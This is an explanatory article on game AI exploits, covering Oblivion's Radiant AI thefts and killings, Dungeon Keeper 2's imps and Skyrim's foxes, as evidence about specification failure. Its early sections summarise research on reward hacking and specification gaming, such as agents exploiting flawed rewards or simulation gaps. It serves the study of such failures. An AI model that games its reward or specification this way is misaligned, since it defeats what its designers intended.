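# Emergent exploits in video game AI as evidence about specification failure

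## How game AI is given goals, and what counts as an exploit

Game AI is the software that makes the decisions in a video game that no person makes, such as where a guard walks, when a rival car overtakes, or how a dungeon is laid out. A character it controls is called a non-player character, or NPC. Developers often tell of NPCs that followed their instructions in ways nobody at the studio wanted. In the best known of these stories, the townspeople of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006) stole and killed to reach their goals. AI safety researchers collect similar cases from machine learning because they bear on a general problem, which is that a machine acts on what people write down, even when that differs from what they want.

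Whether a story is a case of specification failure depends on how the character got its behaviour. A studio can write the behaviour directly, state a goal and let software find the means, or train the character with rewards. A hungry villager can illustrate all three methods.

### Scripts, goals and rewards

A script spells out behaviour step by step. One common form is the finite state machine. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the publisher Electronic Arts, describes it as a graph of states with triggers that move the character from one to the next. The villager's might have three states: work, walk to the inn, and eat. Noon triggers the walk, and reaching the table triggers the meal. A behaviour tree arranges similar instructions as branches that the game checks in turn (eat if there is bread in the house, otherwise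 walk to the inn). Neither represents hunger as something for the villager to reduce; only the designer has that goal in mind. If somebody locks the inn, the villager may push against the door until nightfall, and he will never steal food, because nobody wrote a state for stealing.

Scripts still produce surprises. A single state machine for everything a character does would be very hard to manage, as the weblog Grand Text Auto (2008) pointed out, and any change to it could have unexpected results. But those surprises come from tangled instructions rather than from a character finding a clever way to achieve a goal such as eating.

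The second approach gives the villager a goal with a choice of means. The simplest version is a schedule, such as "eat, at noon, near the inn", which leaves him to find the food. Another version scores each available action by how attractive it is at the moment, and the villager takes the one with the highest score. If bread at home scores 5, a meal at the inn 4 and the neighbour's pie 7, he eats the pie. *Action selection techniques*, an overview of such methods, classifies *The Sims* as using this kind of scoring.

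A planner goes further and chains actions together. Jeff Orkin of the studio Monolith Productions described the method for game developers in *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003). He defines a goal as a condition the character wants to satisfy, and an action as a single step with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006), an account of the AI in the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, gives the example of a hungry character named Alma. She can order a pizza if she has the phone number, or bake a pie if she has a recipe. Ordering is assigned a cost of 2 and baking a cost of 8. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost that ends with Alma not hungry, so she bakes only if she doesn't have the phone number.

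With a planner, the villager searches backwards from the goal "not hungry" for the sequence of actions with the lowest total weight. Eating achieves the goal but requires food in hand. He can buy food, which requires a coin and has a weight of 4, or take his neighbour's pie, which requires only that the pie is within reach and has a weight of 2. Theft has the lower weight, so he steals the pie even though he has a coin.

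The designer's obvious fix is to raise the cost of theft to 50, which works as long as the villager has coin or can earn some. Otherwise theft is the only plan left, and the planner will return it at any finite cost, just as Alma falls back on baking. A higher cost only ranks theft below other plans, so to forbid it the designer has to remove the action or add a precondition such as the owner's consent. Monolith controlled its characters partly through the actions it gave them. Orkin describes assigning the same two goals, patrol and kill the enemy, to a soldier, an assassin and a rat. The rat has no attack action, so it patrols.

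Developers want a planner to be free to find its own solutions, but that freedom can also lead it to exploits. In Orkin's 2003 example, a character without ammunition switches on a generator, walks to a mounted laser and fires that instead, a chain of dependencies that the developers need not have foreseen.

The third approach is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Instead of writing the villager's steps, the developers run him through thousands of simulated days and award a point for each meal he eats while hungry. The algorithm strengthens whatever behavior led to points. If running makes villagers hungry faster, the trained villager may spend his days sprinting round the bakery between meals, because getting hungry sooner lets him earn more points.

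Sestini and colleagues tried the method on the goalkeeper's positioning in *EA SPORTS FC 25* and on the movement of foot soldiers in *Battlefield 6*. The soldier's reward is simple. It goes up when the soldier gets closer to a target point and down when he bumps into things. It is harder to write a reward for a goalkeeper who should move like a human professional, and the team calls turning such design goals into a mathematical reward "difficult and unintuitive". But the method makes behaviour easier to revise, because a developer can change the reward and retrain instead of untangling a large state machine. Retraining the goalkeeper takes about twelve hours, down from as much as four days. Reinforcement learning is still uncommon for NPCs. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) cites a study that found characters built on behaviour trees still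 more viable than machine-learned ones.

### Objective, intent and proxy

The sprinting villager meets his objective perfectly. An objective is the goal, score or rule that an AI system acts on, as written, and the villager's is a point per meal. The intent is what the designers wanted the objective to bring about, presumably a villager who seems to lead a life. Nobody can measure that directly, so the designers counted meals as a proxy, which is something measurable used in place of what is wanted.

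A constraint is a rule or physical barrier that limits how a character may meet its objective, such as a lock on the baker's door or the lack of an action for stealing. The objective and constraints together make up the specification. A specification failure occurs when behaviour satisfies the specification but defeats the intent. An exploit is a strategy that succeeds through a gap in the specification or a flaw in the game. Both people and software find exploits. Sestini and colleagues worry about players who find a weakness in the goalkeeper and use it to score repeatedly.

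*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, uses a similar scheme with different names. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is what the designer writes, and the "revealed specification" is what the system actually does. In games, the ideal specification is harder to define because the designer often wants an experience. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) separates playing to win from playing for the experience, where the aim may be a character that is believable, human-like or fun. Winning is much easier to write down as a goal, but an opponent that wins every match can still be unsatisfying to play against.

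Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of the problem with proxies: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of meals eaten may be a fair sign of how well the villagers live as long as no AI is trained to increase it. Such training would also reward every way of eating more that has nothing to do with living well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made the idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, whose owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the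 attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Such unhackable proxies are unusual. If the robot may follow any policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable whenever a bad exchange is possible, even if a given training run never comes across it.

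### Flawed rewards, unstated constraints and plain bugs

The usual name for this subject, "specification gaming", comes from *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of cases that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, posted in April 2018. She merged several earlier collections and looked for behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In *Specification gaming*, an article for DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the collection at around 60 examples. They used "specification" broadly to include the environment in which an agent (an AI system that chooses actions) trains, as well as its reward. Specification gaming is also called "reward hacking", which means that an AI system gains its reward in an unintended way.

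*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In one, the agent stays within the rules, but the reward is flawed and encourages the wrong behavior. One example is an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red*. Its developer, Peter Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. It stopped in the first town, where animated water and flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

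In the other kind of exploit, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment leaves constraints unstated. An agent is bound only by the limits that somebody programmed, without the common sense and physical intuition that human players bring to a game. In a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues presented in 2019, the seekers learned to climb on top of a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. The designers assumed that the simulated world worked in a certain way, but the agent's training did not include that assumption.

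Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how they are repaired. A flawed reward calls for a new reward, and an unstated constraint calls for a change to the environment. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, and hide-and-seek shows why. In an early version the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The researchers used both kinds of repair, adding boundary walls and a penalty for going too far out. The villager who steals a neighbour's pie is just as hard to classify. One designer could say that the penalty for theft was too small and another that theft should have been impossible, and either repair would prevent it.

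Game stories need a third class for comparison, the ordinary software bug, in which the AI chose nothing. Orkin describes one from *No One Lives Forever 2*, an earlier Monolith game. When shot at his desk, a character would finish his work, stand up, push in his chair and then fall down dead. Each of the character's goals carried its own fixed sequence of steps, and only the work goal recorded that he was sitting down, so it had to return him to a standard position before the death goal could take over. No objective ranked standing up above slumping over the desk. A retelling could easily claim that the character valued work above life, but that version would be worthless as evidence about specification failure.

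One kind of unwanted goal falls outside all three classes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learning system can come to pursue the wrong goal even when its specification was correct. If every bakery in the training village had a red roof, a villager correctly rewarded for finding food might learn to seek red roofs instead, and go to a red-roofed fire station in the next village. Scripted characters and planners cannot fail in this way, because a person writes their goals directly.

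### Three questions for every story

Judging an apparent exploit involves asking whether the AI acted on an objective, whether it chose the behaviour because it served that objective, and who says so. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the soldiers of *F.E.A.R.* Players saw squads outflank them. The soldiers did have objectives, including getting into cover, but when a wall stood in the way, the route to the only free cover sometimes ran round the player's side. Orkin calls the apparent flanking a side effect of that. The last survivor of a squad would also shout for reinforcements, and more enemies would soon appear. These were the enemies further along in the level, as Monolith had built no mechanism for calling anyone. One player wrote admiringly on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and then obeyed them, but the game selected those lines of dialogue after it had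 determined what the soldiers would do.

Watching the screen does not answer the second question, which requires knowing what the objective was and what else the character could have done. The source of an account therefore matters. A first-hand account comes from someone who worked on the system and was in a position to know, though it can still be mistaken or flattering. Orkin's account is easier to trust because it takes credit away from his own soldiers.

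First-hand accounts are a biased sample even when they are honest. Dharna and colleagues complain that stories of this kind mostly circulate among researchers as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes, and 16 of their 26 are newly documented first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. Game studios are unlikely to keep a fuller record, since they have less reason to publish their mistakes. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be retold. A villager who murders the baker for a loaf is discussed at conferences for years, while one who starves because he cannot find the door is only logged as a bug. When a studio tells the murder story before the game is released, it also advertises how clever its characters are, whether or not the murder happened as described. Such stories can establish that a kind of failure occurs, and the better ones explain how, but they can't establish how often,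 because nobody counted the times characters behaved as intended.

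## Oblivion: townspeople who stole and killed to reach their goals

Bethesda's role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* has around a thousand NPCs with homes, jobs and daily routines. The studio called the software behind those routines Radiant AI. Project lead Todd Howard explained its purpose when he answered fans' questions in December 2004 (*Oblivion Fan Interview*, preserved on the fan-written encyclopedia UESPWiki). In the previous game, *Morrowind*, Bethesda needed heavy scripting to make a character named Fargoth sneak around, steal a ring and hide it in a tree stump. Howard's early goal for Radiant AI was for such things to happen without a script, and he reported that they now did.

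Howard was more careful about what players would get. When a fan asked whether NPCs acting on their own could produce unscripted quests, he replied that the system could do it, but he wasn't saying that the game would include it.

He had chosen a theft as his target scene. Bethesda wanted townspeople who could steal, so a stolen loaf in the finished game doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong. The problems came from what followed the thefts.

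### Packages and thresholds

Bethesda released its editing tool, the Construction Set, to the public, so outsiders can read the instructions that each non-player character follows. These instructions come in packages, each of which tells the character to do one kind of thing, such as eat, wander or find something, usually at a given time and place. Designers can also attach conditions to a package. In *Talk:AI Package* (2006), on the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki, the Bethesda designer Kurt Kuhlmann told a fan that one solution was to give a character eight packages with different conditions, so that the character would follow whichever one currently applied.

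Of the methods described earlier, this is closest to the schedule. At noon, an NPC in *Oblivion* begins an Eat package, and it is "hungry" in the sense that it needs food to complete the package. Its hunger doesn't build up over the day. Unlike Orkin's characters, it also doesn't compare chains of actions by cost.

The UseItemAt package has a character use an item at a particular spot, such as a sword at a practice target, whereas Find leaves the choice of target to a search. Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Find Package* describes the steps. The NPC walks to a location, and the game looks within a fixed radius for things that match the description, up to a number the designer chose. The NPC then goes to each one and "activates" it, which means picking it up if it is an object or attacking it if it is a creature. If the target is a person, the NPC talks to them, or fights them if it dislikes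 them. If there are too few matches, the NPC wanders while the game checks again from time to time.

A few settings between 0 and 100 determine whether an NPC fights or flees. An NPC attacks another character when its disposition toward them, the game's measure of how much it likes them, falls below its own aggression. According to Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Button*, an NPC with an aggression of 5 or less won't start a fight, but it will defend itself and members of its faction (a group of characters defined by the designers). Confidence determines whether an NPC flees, from always at 0 to never at 100.

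An NPC's responsibility score measures how lawful it is. According to UESPWiki's *Responsibility*, an NPC with a score of 30 or less will steal the items it needs to complete an action. One with a score of 100 reports crimes even when no guard is present.

### From a loaf of bread to a killing

Suppose a designer gives a townsman a responsibility of 10 and a Find package for bread at noon. He has no food on him, so he walks to the inn and finds a loaf that belongs to the innkeeper. A more responsible man would leave it alone, but 10 is below the threshold, so he takes it. If somebody catches him, he owes a fine and a guard comes to arrest him. A player could pay, go to jail or resist arrest, but according to UESPWiki, NPCs cannot go to jail. If the townsman has enough gold, he can pay. If not, he resists, and the guards kill him.

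A player caught stealing is fined half the object's value, or 25 gold for picking a pocket. Many NPCs carry too little to pay even these small fines, so a petty theft can get them killed.

City-Swimmer, one of the reptilian Argonians, regularly dies this way. She lives in the town of Bravil, teaches the player to sneak, and has a responsibility of 5. UESPWiki's *City-Swimmer* lists her breakfast at home at eight and her other meals at noon and six, when she is out in the streets. She steals food for those meals from passersby, often within reach of the guards. A player can save her temporarily by putting food near her.

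Each of the settings behind her death is reasonable. Mealtimes structure her day, a low responsibility suits a woman who knows a suspicious amount about the Thieves Guild, and guards should chase thieves. Probably nobody wanted the player to lose a teacher over a stolen lunch, but the rules produce that result because Bethesda gave the player three ways out of an arrest and most NPCs only two. This is a specification failure that required no ingenuity from the character. The Find procedure doesn't weigh the bread against the guards' likely response. A planner that did might have had her skip the meal instead of stealing it.

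The rule for theft may also be more complicated than the documentation suggests. The Construction Set wiki puts the threshold at a responsibility below 30, and UESPWiki puts it at 30 or less. PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs* includes a first-hand account of Shameer, a vineyard worker whose responsibility is exactly 30, stealing a colleague's lunch. This would confirm UESPWiki's threshold if nothing else triggered theft. But a player in the long-running discussion *Oblivion talk:Responsibility* (UESPWiki, 2007) reported seeing a character with a responsibility of 50 steal, so there may be another trigger.

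Another player investigated in 2012 by changing characters' values with the game's console, a text window for entering commands. He concluded that NPCs also steal when their sneak skill is higher than their responsibility, unless their responsibility is 100. Spells that temporarily raised the sneak skill had no effect, so he thought only the underlying value counted. These are one player's tests, but if he was right, a designer could make an honest character steal just by raising her sneak skill above her responsibility.

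### The skooma dealer

GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes the best-known story about Radiant AI, told by Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on the game. In one quest for the Dark Brotherhood, a guild of assassins, the player can meet a shady merchant who sells a drug called skooma. During testing, the merchant would be dead by the time the player reached him, because characters from the local skooma den wanted the drug, had none, and "were killing the merchant to get it".

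In a technical investigation of Radiant AI published in 2025, the blogger Paavo tested the story in the released game and found that it can't happen there. The addicts never consume any skooma, so they never need more, and the dealer carries none for them to take because merchants in the series keep their stock in hidden chests.

Most of the addicts live in a locked cabin, but three other customers travel to it from elsewhere. Players have filmed these three stuck outside the door, making drinking motions. They look like addicts, but they carry no skooma, have no AI package for finding it, and have no objective that could drive them to rob or kill a dealer.

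The killings could therefore only have happened before release, which is also when Pagliarulo places them. An earlier version may well have had the missing parts. In a 2005 demonstration of the game, a character drinks a potion, and a skooma package modelled on Eat would have sent addicts to look for more. The addicts would also have needed to be able to detect the dealer's stock, which may have been possible because the developers had not yet moved it out of reach.

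How the dealer died is harder to reconstruct. An addict might have botched an attempt to pick his pocket and ended up in a fight, in which case killing him "to get it" is a designer's quick summary of a failed theft. Alternatively, the early software might have treated killing as a way to obtain an item. In the released game, taking things from a dead NPC doesn't count as stealing, which would suit such a strategy, but nothing in the documentation shows an NPC using it. Pagliarulo's account is good evidence that the AI ruined a quest during testing, but much weaker evidence that the addicts killed the dealer as a means to an end.

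### Stories with no name attached

Four other anecdotes often accompany the skooma story, but all four are less well sourced because the usual retellings do not name a developer who saw the events. Some fit the system that Bethesda released better than others.

The story of the minotaur and the unicorn fits the aggression rule best. Bethesda reportedly assigned a minotaur to protect a unicorn, but the minotaur kept attacking it. The rule would produce this behavior if the minotaur's disposition toward the unicorn was too low. PC Gamer describes a video of a similar case in the released game, in which Rena Bruiant says she loves dogs while her husband Rimalus hits the family dog with a hammer. His aggression is 50 and hers is 5, and the studio forgot to add him to the Bruiant family's faction. He and the minotaur attack because their aggression exceeds their disposition toward the animal,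 not as a means to some other goal.

In the story of the rake and the broom, one character has a rake and is told to rake leaves, and another has a broom and is told to sweep. The testers swap the tools, and one character kills the other to get the right tool back. Part of this is plausible, since low-responsibility NPCs do take items they need, including from other people's pockets, and a bungled theft could turn violent. As with the skooma dealer, the claim that one character killed the other in order to get the tool is doubtful.

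There is more reason to doubt the story of the Skull of Corruption, a magic staff that creates an evil copy of its target. In the story, a tester drops the staff, an NPC picks it up and uses it on the player, and the copy kills everyone in sight. The Find package does let NPCs pick up objects. But FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), an interview with Bruce Nesmith, lead designer of the next game in the series, *Skyrim*, lists NPCs picking up or fighting over a dropped item among the things that "just couldn't be done in Oblivion". That claim is too broad, since players have seen NPCs pick up food from the floor, but using a dropped weapon against its owner is a much larger step. Even if the event took place, the massacre was an effect of the staff, and the NPC need not have intended it.

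The story of the hungry guard is the least convincing. He leaves his post to find food, the other guards go after him to arrest him, and the townspeople notice that nobody is enforcing the law and loot the shops. A guard leaving to eat is plausible, but the looting would require townspeople to keep track of whether guards are around and become less honest when they are gone. The documented system has no such mechanism. Responsibility is a fixed number for nearly every character, and NPCs below the threshold steal only what a package requires. A few NPCs stealing food as usual, unpunished while the guards were away, might have looked like looting to somebody who expected it.

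### Repairs, one character at a time

Pagliarulo wrote that the team had to "consciously tone down" some behaviour because it was breaking quests. He compared the experience to running *The Sims* with characters inclined to murder and steal. He thought much of it was funny, but that designers need some control over the scenes they have built.

Bethesda mostly exercised that control case by case. A designer could raise one character's responsibility or put two enemies in a shared faction so they would leave each other alone. In a Thieves Guild quest called The Elven Maiden, the plot requires an NPC to go to jail, so Bethesda gave the guard a special script for sending that one prisoner there. A general rule that sent NPCs to jail would have saved City-Swimmer as well, but it would also have taken shopkeepers and quest characters away from their posts. Bethesda gave the broadest protection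 to characters needed for the main story or a guild's quests, making them impossible to kill while those quests required them.

Fans have continued in the same way. The Unofficial Oblivion Patch, a collection of corrections by players, has City-Swimmer eat at home so that she no longer dies for stealing. She stays in character as a sneak, and the patch leaves the threshold for theft and the treatment of arrested NPCs unchanged.

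Such repairs are weak because somebody has to notice each case. Ohtimbar, a low-ranking member of the Fighters Guild, has a responsibility of 0. The video maker Bacon_, interviewed by PC Gamer, thinks this was probably an accident. In one of his videos, Ohtimbar complains to an innkeeper about the harsh fines in town, crouches, steals food from a nearby table and eats it as the conversation continues.

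Other cases appear only after many hours of play. Bacon_ gives the example of Ontus Vanin, who is slightly more aggressive than most people and dislikes members of the Mages Guild, more so as the player rises in rank. At the start of the game his disposition is above his aggression, so he is harmless, and a tester who met him only with a new character would see nothing wrong. But if the player becomes head of the guild, he may attack them in the street.

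The same tools could also produce violence that the designers wanted. Each of the game's seven goblin tribes has a sacred staff called a totem. If the player steals one, its owners send out a war party, and if the player leaves it in another tribe's lair, the two tribes go to war. Kuhlmann, whose remarks to Eurogamer appear in PC Gamer, first built this for a single side quest and then extended it to all the tribes. The goblins head for the totem, wherever it is, using Find, which he called one of the "rarely used but powerful" features of the AI. They fight over an object they need, much as the addicts are supposed to have done, but the designers intended this fight. The system still breaks easily. According to Gamereactor, Kuhlmann guessed that its scripts do not update properly when the player uses the wait command.

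### Causes that players never saw

By 2004, Howard had also recognised that the new system could make a character behave like Fargoth, but that players who didn't know what the character was up to would either miss the behaviour or think it looked "really odd". Bethesda was by then working to make the behaviour easier to perceive.

The same concern led the studio to rule out theft from the player. An NPC who took a sword from the player's house would have been following the rules, but the player would have seen only that the sword was missing and blamed a bug.

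Players discussed a similar incident on UESPWiki. In 2011 a player who had bought Battlehorn Castle, an extra sold for real money, noticed one of his guards taking grapes from a crate where he kept supplies. The guard had a responsibility of 100 and should never have stolen anything. The player also found that the guards would take stolen sweetcakes from the crate but leave stolen food on the floor alone. He thought of the castle as his because he had paid for it, but more than a year later another player checked the Construction Set and found that the castle has no owner in the game's data. The crate was therefore common property, and the game's rules did not count taking food from it as theft.

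Another contributor to that discussion found that a single attack from hiding could bring every enemy in certain dungeons running, even from far away. When he changed the enemies' responsibility values, the effect disappeared at 27 or below. He theorized that enemies who haven't yet noticed the player count as peaceful characters, so a sneak attack is an assault on a friendly person and the more responsible villains respond to it as a crime. He called it a bug, probably an oversight by Bethesda, which seems fair, though the software was still applying a rule about lawfulness to characters nobody had meant to be lawful.

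Even developers could not always explain what the characters did. Nesmith recalls talking to an NPC in *Oblivion* during the main story when a guard ran past the door, chasing a deer and shouting "You can't get away with that!" He gives this as an example of the AI at its most visible, but doesn't say why the guard was chasing the deer.

A designer who wants players to appreciate purposeful characters has to show them the purpose, because otherwise a character acting for a reason looks the same as one that is malfunctioning. This also affects playtesting, since a tester who reports that a merchant is dead still has to find the cause. Nobody could tell from City-Swimmer's body in the street that the fix is to have her eat at home.

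### Was the AI "dumbed down"?

Many players came to believe that Bethesda had crippled Radiant AI before release. The GamesBeat writer felt the characters had been "lobotomized", and could remember only one strange event in more than 200 hours of play, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. The Escapist repeats the view that the AI had to be "dialed back" because it could have caused chaos in the game world. But Pagliarulo said that Bethesda removed no functionality.

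Both sides can be largely right, because toning down what characters do is different from removing what the software allows. The released game still has theft, pickpocketing, arrests and fatal fights with guards. On PC, a player can lower an honest townsman's responsibility with one console command, and he will steal by his next meal. This wouldn't work if Bethesda had cut that part of the system. The characters' numerical settings and schedules explain most of the calm, since most characters are too responsible to steal or have food where they need it.

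Drinking potions may be an exception, since a character drinks one in the 2005 demonstration and the addicts in the finished game never consume their drug. But one character in a demonstration is weak evidence of a general ability, and much of the disappointment came from the stories themselves. Players who had read about murderous addicts expected to meet them, although Pagliarulo had told the story as an example of behavior the team needed to stop.

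The claim of simplification is stronger for the later games. *Skyrim* (2011) scored aggression and responsibility, now called morality, from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 100, and its disposition scale ran from −4 to 4. According to PC Gamer, its NPCs seem unable to commit crimes on their own initiative. A coarser scale makes mistakes such as Rimalus's easier to spot, but it leaves less room for differences between characters.

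Nesmith disputes that the AI became shallower. He argues that Radiant AI did more in *Skyrim* and that players noticed it less because it worked more smoothly, though he offers this "with or without evidence" and is defending his own game. He describes one large addition in PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing*. Howard had sketched a hero on a napkin, surrounded by houses and monsters, and asked for a world that would react to the player. Nesmith and Kuhlmann proposed that the game monitor certain events. If the player killed somebody, for example, it could pick one of the victim's relatives to seek revenge. Howard liked the idea but wanted some events that didn't involve killing. The designers came back with about 30 actions to monitor, such as picking up an item or moving to a new location, and nearly all of them went into the game.

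The method gives designers back much of the control that Pagliarulo had missed. When an event occurs, *Skyrim*'s quest system goes through a list of possible quests and starts one if the conditions its designers attached to it hold. If they haven't prepared a suitable quest, the system does nothing. In *Oblivion*, by contrast, a character like City-Swimmer who can't find food of her own at noon goes on to steal somebody else's.

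## Dungeon Keeper 2 and Skyrim: simple rules followed too far

In Bullfrog's 1999 strategy game *Dungeon Keeper 2*, the player runs an underground lair staffed by small workers called imps. They dig tunnels and rooms, carry gold to the treasury, reinforce the walls and drag corpses to the graveyard. In *Unexpected Results*, Michael Carr-Robb-John (2010) recalls programming their AI. Anywhere from four to more than a hundred imps had to organise themselves as a team, responding to the player's orders and to jobs that other parts of the game generated.

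As one stress test, the developers left the game running overnight. In the morning they usually found that it was either working or had crashed, but Carr-Robb-John describes two exceptions.

### Imps that killed each other

One test level had a dungeon heart, the room a player must protect to stay in the game, in the middle of a cleared area. The team expected that by morning the imps would have walled and paved the whole area, and that four of them would be standing idle. The team found a dirt floor littered with dead imps, and watched for a few minutes as new imps appeared, attacked each other and died.

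The fault was in the combat system, which used a calculation called "Fear and Threat". According to *The Dungeon Keeper 2 Official Editor Manual v1.1*, a creature's fear setting determines how easily it is scared, and its threat setting determines how much it scares others. The calculation normally excluded a creature's teammates, but a minor change caused it to include them, and each imp then rated its teammates as threatening enough to attack.

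Somebody had also increased how long bodies stay on the ground. That suited ordinary creatures, but the game replaces dead imps automatically and quickly. If an imp died every ten seconds, keeping each body for five minutes instead of ten seconds would leave about thirty on the floor instead of about one.

This was an ordinary software bug. The imps' job was to build the dungeon, and killing each other didn't help with that. As with Rimalus Bruiant and the family dog in *Oblivion*, the game compared numbers without treating the victim as a friend. The obvious fix is to make the calculation skip teammates again.

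### The dwarf in the menu

The other test ran overnight on the main menu, where the developers displayed different creatures in a cage. This time the cage held a pacing dwarf. In the morning the dwarf was dead and the dungeon around him was in pieces.

The team first thought the dwarf had starved, but starvation would have turned him into a skeleton warrior. The menu was a level of the game, with a special camera and a layer of buttons on top. Every level had to have a dungeon heart, and a heart comes with imps. When the developers moved a debugging camera around, they saw that the imps had dug into the display area in search of new land to claim. The imps had found the dwarf there and killed him.

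These imps were doing their job by claiming land. Claimed land produces mana, the magical energy that powers the player's spells, the traps and the imps themselves, so expansion normally helps a dungeon. The objective was sound, but the specification lacked a constraint. The developers thought of the menu as scenery, but nothing in the level marked where the scenery began. A separate rule led to the dwarf's death. Dwarves belong to the heroes, the dungeon's enemies, so a fight was likely once the imps reached him, whether or not it gained them any land.

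It is unclear what made the imps dig. In the released game, players tag the terrain they want their imps to dig, and the manual warns that a computer-controlled player may fail to tag a route to its gold. Nobody was at the menu to tag anything, so a computer-controlled player may have been giving the orders, or the imps in that version may have dug without orders. Either way, some part of the software was expanding the dungeon with no limit on where it could go.

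The team fixed this by surrounding the display area with impenetrable walls. They could not simply have removed the dungeon heart or the imps, because the editor will not save a level without a heart, and the game creates four imps after a short delay if the designer places none. Making imps less inclined to claim land would have made them worse workers in every other level, and might only have postponed the break-in. A wall they cannot dig through stops them however strongly the rules favour expansion. Designers can set a similar limit on computer-controlled opponents by drawing a rectangle on the map in the editor, and the opponent will build no rooms outside it. Both methods protect only the places where somebody thought to use them.

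Carr-Robb-John was writing more than ten years after the game came out, and he regrets having no pictures of either incident. But he built the imps' AI, and he gives a specific cause for each failure. He also says developers rarely record such moments. He began collecting clips around 2004, on later projects, but legal issues prevent him from publishing any. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to check stories like these against.

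### What a night's run can find

The industry calls this kind of test soak testing. *Soak testing*, a glossary entry from the company modl.ai, describes it as leaving a game running for a long time in its various modes without any input. Testers usually look for errors that build up, such as a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. They record figures such as memory use and response time at the start and compare them with those at the end, according to TechTarget's *soak testing*.

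Those figures probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with the dwarf, since the game was still running. Somebody had to switch on the monitor and know what should have been on it. Carr-Robb-John's team could spot the problem at a glance in both cases because they knew exactly what they should see (four idle imps in a paved room, one live dwarf in a cage).

Long runs find two kinds of fault that short ones tend to miss. The first is the fault that rarely appears. If a fault has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any given minute, a ten-minute test has about a 1% chance of catching it, and a ten-hour overnight run has about a 45% chance. Sixty separate ten-minute tests would do as well as the overnight run.

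The second kind of fault builds up over time, so short tests can miss it however many are run. If the imps needed more than ten minutes to dig through to the cage, the dwarf would have survived all sixty ten-minute tests, because each restart puts the rock back. The manual warns of another fault of this kind. A designer can set a level's script to create new enemies whenever a condition holds and to repeat this "Always", but a mistake can then produce creatures endlessly until the game becomes very slow and probably crashes. The manual suggests setting a limit, such as 30 repeats. In a five-minute test, the large number of enemies might look intentional.

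The developers did not strictly need an overnight run to discover the murderous imps, since they saw the fighting within minutes of looking. The heap of bodies only made it hard to overlook. They did need an overnight run to find the menu problem, because human players and testers normally leave a menu within seconds.

Leaving a game alone also can't reveal anything that depends on what a player does. It would never have exposed Ontus Vanin in *Oblivion*, who turns hostile only as the player rises in the Mages Guild. Finding such cases requires a player, either a person or a trained agent like those that searched for weaknesses in *NHL 26*.

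### Foxes and triangles

Wild foxes in *Skyrim* run away when the player approaches. In UESP's *Skyrim talk:Fox* (2013), a contributor reported rumours that a fox, if followed for long enough, leads the player to treasure or a new location. Another had heard the same but didn't think anyone had proved it. Playing the game is a poor way to test the rumour, because Bethesda placed camps and ruins throughout the countryside. A player who follows anything for long enough will reach one, and will probably remember the foxes that led to treasure better than those that didn't.

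In 2021 Joel Burgess, a former *Skyrim* level designer, gave an explanation on Twitter, which PC Gamer's *Skyrim's 'treasure fox' myth has been explained* quotes at length. His explanation is based on the navigation mesh, or navmesh, an invisible layer of connected triangles that covers the ground where characters can walk. The game plans a route by looking for a chain of neighbouring triangles from the character to its destination.

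CreationKit Wiki's *Bethesda Tutorial Navmesh*, a lesson for people who build their own levels, explains how to make a navmesh. The designer usually has the software generate a first version and then corrects it by hand. Three points on the floor make a triangle, and each further point can add another triangle to an existing edge. The mesh has to go around fixed obstacles such as barrels, so a cluttered place needs many small triangles. The tutorial also advises designers to keep the mesh simple so that it is easier to edit and runs faster. Burgess describes the resulting mesh as having a few big triangles in the wilderness and more, smaller ones wherever there is extra detail or a higher chance of combat.

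The game also spends different amounts of computation on different characters. For a bandit attacking the player, it runs a full set of checks many times a second, which includes distance and line of sight. It updates a trader walking a distant route only every several minutes. Foxes get an intermediate amount of computation because they are too close to the player for the crudest method but do little except run away. Burgess says of the fox that "it's trying to get 100 *triangles* away" from the player, rather than 100 metres. A fox can find that many most easily in the camps and ruins, which Bethesda had filled with treasure.

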